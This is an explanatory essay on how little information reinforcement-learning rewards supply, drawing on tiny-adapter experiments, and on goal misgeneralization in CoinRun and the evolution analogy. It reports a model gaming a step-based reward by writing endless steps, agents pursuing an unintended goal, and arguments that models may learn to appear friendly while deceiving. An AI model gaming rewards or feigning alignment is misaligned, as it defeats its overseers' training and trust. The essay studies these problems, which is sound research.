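The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with next-token training, token by token. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone gains about 11 bits from seeing the next token. A model that also uses context gains about 3 bits, which the article treats as typical of most next-token training.

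Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they get a reward, so they receive less than 0.0001 bits per token. A task that takes a person an hour or more might need a million tokens, though this figure is the article's guess. On these figures, next-token training offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

The article checks its 3-bit estimate against GPT-4, assuming it has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text. It counts 30 trillion bits of storage in the parameters, or 3 bits per token. That is the space needed to write the parameters down, but experiments described below find that a parameter stores only 2 to 4 bits, which would be less than half a bit per token. Three bits may still be a fair estimate of what each token supplies, but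 this check doesn't show that models store that much.

The article warns that all these figures are upper bounds, and that a model may learn much less information than training supplies. It also says that rewarding partial success could raise the bound, though perhaps not by many useful bits.

### Full results from a small adapter

If rewards supply so few bits, a model shouldn't need to change many of its parameters to store them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices. An adapter's rank is the narrow dimension of its thin matrices. The researchers compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full tuning, which changes every weight, and tried a range of learning rates (training step sizes) for each.

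They first trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on example answers from an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, generally sooner at lower ranks, as we would expect if they were running out of capacity.

When trained with rewards, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy even with rank-1 adapters as with full tuning, within the noise in the results. This held on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for full tuning and for adapters of different ranks. In both cases the models learned to backtrack and check their work.

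The article explains this by counting bits. Training on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

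The match at rank 1 fits this explanation but is a weak test of it. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 6 million bits, so it would have had room even if the rewards had supplied ten times as much. A stronger test would use an adapter too small to hold everything the rewards supply.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built such an adapter. An ordinary LoRA adapter can't shrink below rank 1, which still means millions of parameters in a large model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to:

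W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original matrix, in this case the top two. The P's are small random matrices that stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. All the layers can share these numbers, so changing one number can adjust the whole network in a fixed, random way.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K with 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised tuning on example solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

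Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers could hold at most 0.2% of that. Counting attempts therefore greatly overestimates how much the model had to store to improve this much.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K as 88%, based on another team's evaluation. If the two evaluations used different prompts or accepted different answer formats, much of the 15-point gain could come from presenting answers in the expected way.

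Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems, with these results:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

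On average, tuning 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from full tuning, and tuning 196 gave 87%. These comparisons also depend on the first and last rows, which the other team supplied. The pattern varies between models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which is specialized in mathematics, tuning 196 numbers gave only 29% of the improvement.

### Testing the 208-bit ceiling

Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, so training could choose among at most that many models. But this limit would be misleading if information about the problems had entered the model in some other way.

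The random matrices add no bits, even though they contain far more numbers than the trained part. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) explain why in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A random seed chosen before training determines the matrices, and the original weights determine U, Σ and V, so all of these would have been the same whatever the model learned. If a researcher tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best, the choice would add about 10 bits.

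Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best one. Choosing among seven options takes 2.8 bits, but this doesn't raise the ceiling, because we can rebuild the model from the 13 numbers without knowing the learning rate. The choice could still make the reported accuracy slightly too high if they used the same test problems to choose the rate and measure accuracy.

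Earlier exposure to similar problems is a more serious concern. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main tests because Qwen's original training had included data that improved its mathematical performance. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and that it barely improved with fewer than five parameters. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar examples before.

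Even without such exposure, the base model supplies most of what is needed. If two people own the same book, one can direct the other to a long proof by sending only a page number, because the other already has the text. Similarly, 208 bits may be enough to specify a better model to someone who already has the original 7.6 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already contains the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

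The number of bits stored also differs from the KL divergence. In the earlier example, training a model to always open with "Sure" added 1 bit of KL divergence per answer. That comes to 7,500 bits over 7,500 problems, yet adjusting a single parameter could be enough to make the model always open that way.

### A search that sees only the scores

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters without using the model's solutions. Their program picks values for the adapter's few parameters, has the model attempt a batch of problems and records how many it gets right. It then fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next values.

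This search gets even less information than the one-bit limit allows. For a batch of 100 problems, for example, the score has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits. GRPO also uses the text of every attempt, so if that text contained information about which answers are right, the search should be at a disadvantage compared with GRPO.

In 2,098 training runs on ten models from four families, the search matched or beat GRPO with four or fewer trained parameters. With two parameters, it was almost 5 points ahead on both GSM8K and MATH for Qwen2.5-7B, and within 0.2 points of GRPO for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Some of these near-ties may be weak evidence that the two methods work equally well, since Llama hardly improved with so few parameters in the earlier experiments.

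Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the models with greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token. On average, their search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, while GRPO used 101,000. Fewer than 2,000 bits of reward were therefore enough for the same gain. The comparison favours the search, because only the search can optimize greedy accuracy directly.

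### How many bits a parameter stores

A parameter that takes up 16 bits in a file may store much less than 16 bits of what a model has learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters store by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each sequence contained 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorized the difference.

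Tan and colleagues kept adding sequences until the adapters could hold no more. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and full tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. These figures are lower bounds, because storage was still rising slowly when training ended. They are close to the earlier estimates for whole models that Tan and colleagues cite, which are 3.6 bits per parameter from a study led by John Morris and 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li.

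Capacity also depends on where the parameters are, so the parameter count is only a rough guide to it. Adapters on MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines likewise found that adapters on attention layers alone performed worse, even with the same number of parameters.

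If TinyLoRA's parameters stored 2 to 3.95 bits each, 13 of them would hold only 26 to 51 bits. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues measured had about 12,000 parameters. But Zhu and colleagues provide some support for it. They rounded each parameter of a larger trained TinyLoRA adapter to one of five levels, or 2.3 bits, and report only a minor loss of performance. Thirteen parameters rounded this way would take up 30 bits.

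Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even when the adapters had the same total size in bytes. Training may therefore need more precision than the finished adapter does.

### Memorized answers and general skill

Tan and colleagues also compared what supervised tuning and GRPO store in the same adapter. They trained a small Qwen model on three-digit addition, using example answers for supervised tuning and rewards for GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly higher. The researchers measured memorization by how much better the adapters predicted answers to training problems than to new ones. After they subtracted the difference that appeared in adapters trained on other sums, they found that supervised tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57.

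GRPO can train a model to memorize answers that it already produces often. A reward carries at most 1 bit, but the attempt it reinforces contains a whole answer. The result is very different when the model rarely guesses the answer.

The researchers planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in secret eight-digit numbers. GRPO stored none of it. The model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, so it never received a reward for one. When a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 attempts at it, and at most ten were right.

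A person told once that their guess was right would know the code. Yet even the code guessed correctly ten times became only 0.48 bits more probable, too little to count as stored. GRPO can thus learn far less than an ideal learner could from the same rewards.

An adapter too small to memorize its training problems must have learned something that applies to many of them. Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose an adapter takes C bits to describe and was trained on m problems. With 95% confidence, and leaving out a smaller term for chance in the model's sampled answers:

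accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m ]

The guarantee holds because there are only about 2^C possible adapters of that size. If C is small compared with m, it is unlikely that any of them would do much better on the training problems than on new ones by luck.

The amount subtracted is about 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems. It is far more than 100 points for a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters, so the formula gives no guarantee for the larger adapter, though it may generalize just as well.

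Zhu and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each adapter had 3,984 numbers rounded to five levels, or at most about 9,400 bits. They could guarantee accuracy 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of what the adapters achieved. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source, and an answer counts as right whenever the checking program accepts it.

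### Can so few bits be enough?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly in a few hundred updates, even though it supplies little information. The usual explanation is that the reward depends only on success, so all of its bits concern the task, while the bits from next-token training are mostly about other things. To predict a web page, a model has to learn names, spellings and turns of phrase that don't affect whether a solution is correct.

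Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about supervised tuning. An example solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to imitate all of them. With rewards, the model attempts the same problem many times. Features that lead to right answers are rewarded consistently, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for why supervised tuning did so poorly with 13 numbers. Another possible explanation is that the model didn't write the example solutions itself. The researchers note that supervised tuning might work differently if it had.

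On this account, the bits are still few, and they are enough only if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. No model could learn English from scratch this way. Before using rewards, developers often continue next-token training on material similar to the task, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

A single reward for a 10,000-token attempt doesn't identify which step led to the answer, and a model can receive it for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

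The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article accepts that some bits are worth more than others, but suggests that having so few limits how broadly a model improves. Next-token training improved models in thousands of areas that nobody had targeted, whereas rewards may improve a model greatly on the chosen tasks and do little elsewhere. The article gives DeepMind's game-playing systems as a precedent. They became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made a second harder to learn. The experiments with tiny adapters can't settle this, because Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each subject.

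### Denser signals

Developers can also give a model more information per attempt. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with ordinary rewards, then used it to train their small adapters. These adapters received about 10% more reward on mathematics than similar ones trained directly on right-or-wrong rewards for the same number of updates.

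Distillation can't give the student more information about the rule for right answers than the teacher has. In these experiments, each teacher learned from about 100,000 attempts, so in mathematics its rewards supplied at most about 100,000 bits. The student gets what the teacher learned from those rewards in a form that is easier to use, along with whatever the teacher's original weights contained.

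If denser signals supply more bits, they might also require larger adapters. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course report, tested this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model got 37.5% of the MATH test problems right before training. Gernitis trained it with a reward for the final answer, for each step of the solution or for each token:

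| Reward given for | Accuracy with a rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step, at its peak | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token, from a teacher | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 was enough in every case, but the runs were too short to support Gernitis's conclusion that the capacity argument is false. They produced at most 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on a model of similar size could store at least 2.3 million bits, so even one useful bit per token would barely have filled an adapter of that capacity. With only 100 test problems, small differences would also have been hard to detect.

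The results show that a denser signal isn't necessarily better. The final-answer reward produced the largest improvement, though it supplied at most one bit per attempt, or 1,600 bits in the whole run.

Training with the step-by-step reward eventually failed. A second model scored how promising each step looked, without knowing the correct answer, and for each step the training method added up the scores of all the steps that followed. This produced very large updates early in training and meant the model could increase its reward by writing more steps. Accuracy peaked between the 20th and 40th updates. By the 80th it had fallen to almost zero, because the model was filling its available space with steps and no longer gave an answer.

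## An agent whose rewards fit two goals

Even when every reward is correct, training may not determine which goal an agent learns to pursue. If two goals would have earned the same rewards throughout training, the agent could have learned either, just as the plants that were always exposed to drought and salt together could have adapted to either. The standard demonstration uses a simple video game.

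### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

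*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained for.

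In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moves right and sometimes jumps, whatever is on the screen, got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie along the way. The trained agent's extra 3.6 points could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

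These rates aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test, and raising that share made them more likely still. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

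### Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged

To see why the original training couldn't settle the matter, suppose it selects among 1,000 ready-made policies. One seeks the coin, 19 run to the right, and 980 never reach the end. If each policy grows in proportion to its reward, mean reward cancels from the ratio of any two policies:

new(coin) / new(right) = [ old(coin) / old(right) ] × [ reward(coin) / reward(right) ]

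When the coin is at the end of every level, the last factor is 1. The failures disappear after one round, which leaves 5% coin-seekers and 95% right-runners. The odds are still 1 to 19, and they would be the same after a million rounds.

The population has changed a lot, since D(new||old) is log₂50, or 5.64 bits. But those bits only distinguish policies that succeed from policies that fail, not policies that seek the coin from policies that seek the right-hand end. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their relative odds. So does reward tuning with a KL penalty, whose optimum multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. When Δr is zero, this factor is 1 and the odds stay the same.

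Suppose a designer chooses at random between rewarding the agent for touching the coin and rewarding it for reaching the end. Both rules give rewards at the same moments on the training levels. With the same random seed, any training method would therefore produce identical weights under either rule, so the weights contain zero bits of information about which rule the designer chose.

Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing bit separately. They used a proprietary algorithm that let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that instead pursued the average of the two functions,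 with no choice by a person, got it 65.42% of the time.

One bit was enough only because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their method could scale to a full solution, but one game is weak evidence for that.

### When one goal earns slightly less

Now suppose that the right-runner earns 99% of the coin-seeker's reward, but starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Each round of selection multiplies those odds by 0.99, so the number of rounds needed to make them even is:

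ln 1,000 / ln(1/0.99) = 687

In bits, the right-runner starts 9.97 ahead and loses 0.0145 a round. The number of rounds depends heavily on the gap in reward:

| Right-runner's reward, as a share of the coin-seeker's | Bits per round in favour of the coin-seeker | Rounds to cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Never |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | about 6,900 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 690 |
| 90% | 0.152 | about 66 |
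| 50% | 1 | about 10 |

If the coin is moved in 2% of training levels, a right-runner earns 99.1% of a perfect coin-seeker's reward, assuming it gets every coin at the end of a level and 55.5% of the moved ones, as the crude program did. With that difference in reward, selection would take about 770 rounds to cancel starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right-runner. These odds are invented, but the calculation shows how a small share of unusual levels can eventually outweigh a strong initial preference.

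The figure of 690 rounds also assumes that each round averages a policy's reward over many levels. If a round were a single level and policies with no reward left no copies, the right-runner would disappear the first time it missed a coin.

A KL penalty has the opposite effect, because it limits the total change in the odds however long training lasts. The coin was worth 10 points, so a 1% gap is 0.1 points. If β is also 0.1, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward goal by e, or about 2.72. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against that goal would drop to 368 to 1 and stay there, so the penalty would preserve most of the reference model's preference, even an unwanted one.

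### What gradient training adds

Gradient training changes one network's weights in small steps rather than selecting from a population of finished policies, so it can build a policy that didn't exist at the start. The order in which the network learns things also matters. Running to the right may be easier to learn than recognizing a coin, and once it earns full reward on every level, the rewards provide little signal for learning anything else.

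The odds can also shift when rewards are equal. Random variation between training runs might push a network towards one policy, or one policy might need smaller changes to the weights. In gradient training, "prior odds" therefore has to cover inductive biases, meaning everything about the network and the training method that favours one policy over another. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback.

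Their other experiments give some idea of how these biases work. In one maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. The rewards had fitted colour and shape equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from something other than the rewards.

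In CoinRun, too, the rewards fit more than two goals, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore generalized differently from the same rewards.

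Training also didn't always correct the agent quickly when the two goals earned different rewards. In another maze, agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner. The agents generalized better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large. The selection model would predict a gradual shift toward seeking the cheese, but not how large the region has to be.

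### The argument from human evolution

Many researchers see humans as a much larger case of the same failure. Natural selection favoured traits that increased inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, including through relatives. Yet most people don't try to maximize it. They want food, love and friendship, and many use contraception.

The strongest form of the argument is that humans are proof that a long and powerful process of selection for one thing can produce minds that want another, not that training works like evolution in detail. Among our ancestors, a taste for sugar and fat led to healthy eating. The AI researcher Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people then invented Oreos and Doritos, and that a small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured became a large one. He expects the helpfulness of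 current AI systems to break down similarly as technology advances.

Langosco and colleagues add a general reason to expect such substitutes. A difficult goal usually has many subgoals that are simpler and give more frequent feedback, as eating is to leaving descendants. The researchers cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained to pursue a substitute. A process that rewards results may therefore favour the substitute as long as training conditions last.

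Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give an explanation based on information. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a brain could represent these with little help from its genes. Nothing they saw or felt revealed that DNA existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. A human who wanted genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of it, which would have taken a much longer genetic description. The paper notes that machine learning seems to differ here, because evolution had to specify the brain through DNA.

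In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion from this difference. They say that selection could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation and had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which favoured simple solutions. Genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so a model could learn to appear friendly without being friendly. They therefore expect AI systems to differ from us more than the analogy with evolution suggests.

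### The reply from the genome

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that AI training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, not to evolution. Selection acts on the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and internal rewards. The brain then learns values over a lifetime, and death erases nearly all of that learning except what culture passes on. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. AI training directly changes the weights, which store what a model has learned.

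On this view, our ancestors and modern humans are separate training runs, because each generation starts with a fresh brain and learns in its own environment. Two learners with different training will usually differ more than one learner does in two settings, so the human case would lead us to overestimate how badly a trained model is likely to generalize.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that people come to want ice cream because they eat it and their brains' reward circuits respond, an explanation that involves no failure to generalize. His lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", which he admits may not be easy. He also argues that selection could never have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept, whereas language models encounter human values throughout their training text. Pope accepts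 that the genome is an information bottleneck, but he thinks it matters more that selection shaped a learning process rather than a finished mind.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far when he says we shouldn't cite evolution at all once we understand how its results came about. By that standard, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but Pope is right that a past case is much weaker evidence about a new one if the new one lacks the mechanism behind the earlier result.

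How much of it is missing depends partly on an older dispute about the brain. The researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), says that evolution mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasts this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker's side.

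CoinRun avoids this dispute because it involves one network, trained directly on the reward and then tested without further training, which is the comparison Pope says evolution can't provide. The agent still ran past the coin in testing. Pope's advice would not have prevented this, since the agent had no opportunity to run past a coin in training and so was never rewarded for it. The coin was also visible during training, so a learner won't necessarily pursue the right object just because it appears in the learner's input.

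But the same experiment supports Pope's claim that such failures can be easy to correct. Designers could see the mistake, add levels that distinguished the two goals and train the agent again. The experiment also provides little evidence for or against his point on concepts, because a network trained only on CoinRun has learned far less about coins than a language model has about human values.

### Which premises bit counts can test

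The limited capacity of the genome is the easiest premise to check. The genome holds 6 billion bits, less than 1% of what a model with 405 billion parameters could store at 2 bits each. "A handful" of bits per generation may be an underestimate, since newer limits allow hundreds, but that hardly narrows the difference in capacity. Both sides accept the bottleneck and draw opposite conclusions from it, so measuring it more accurately won't settle their disagreement.

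The kind of training that supplies the bits matters more. Next-token training can fill a large network with detail, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt. When developers use such rewards to shape a model's goals, this part of training is narrow too. Their worry doesn't depend on rewards carrying much information, because a model could still draw on the many patterns it already has, including deceptive ones.

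We can also use the odds formula to test whether selection ever acted on a population that included both people who directly wanted genetic fitness and people who wanted substitutes for it, such as food and love. Suppose that one ancestral human in 1,000 had inherited the direct desire, and that it raised their number of offspring by about 1% compared with the others. The two types would have been equally common after about 690 generations, or 14,000 years, which is far shorter than the span of human evolution.

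Such people didn't take over, perhaps because they never existed, because wanting fitness directly brought no lasting advantage, or because they appeared only a few at a time and died out by chance. If they never existed, Pope's explanation is right, because selection can't favour a type with a frequency of zero. If they existed but did no better, the human case resembles CoinRun with the coin at the end of every level. In all three cases, selection lacked a steady supply of a better type to spread.

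We can't determine from bit counts whether a neural network learns the way a brain does, or whether a model that understands human values will adopt them. Both questions are about the prior odds, which researchers have to measure by experiment for language models.

### Changing the odds in a language model

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on language models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. Alignment midtraining is an extra stage that trains a model on text intended to shape its motivations before developers fine-tune its behaviour. The researchers used between 10 million and 1 billion tokens of such text. Among other things, they tested whether it affected what a model learned from later examples.

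A midtrained model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples followed the intended principles, called the Charter, 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. If the examples fitted the Charter and its alternatives equally well, they provided no evidence for the Charter over the alternatives, so the preference must have come from the midtraining, the original model or the biases of the training method.

This supports Pope's view that text can influence which goal a model learns, even when later training doesn't distinguish between the goals. The paper also found that midtraining improved how models behaved in situations that fine-tuning had not covered. It cites work by Kutasov and colleagues in which some of the effects lasted through later reinforcement learning.

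However, midtraining was less effective when it only described a behaviour and neither stage of training included a direct example. A model can evidently be trained on a description of a principle without reliably acting on it. The researchers conclude that midtraining works well alongside fine-tuning but can't make up for all of fine-tuning's structural weaknesses. In CoinRun, too, the reliable remedy was to include training levels in which only one of the two goals earned a reward.
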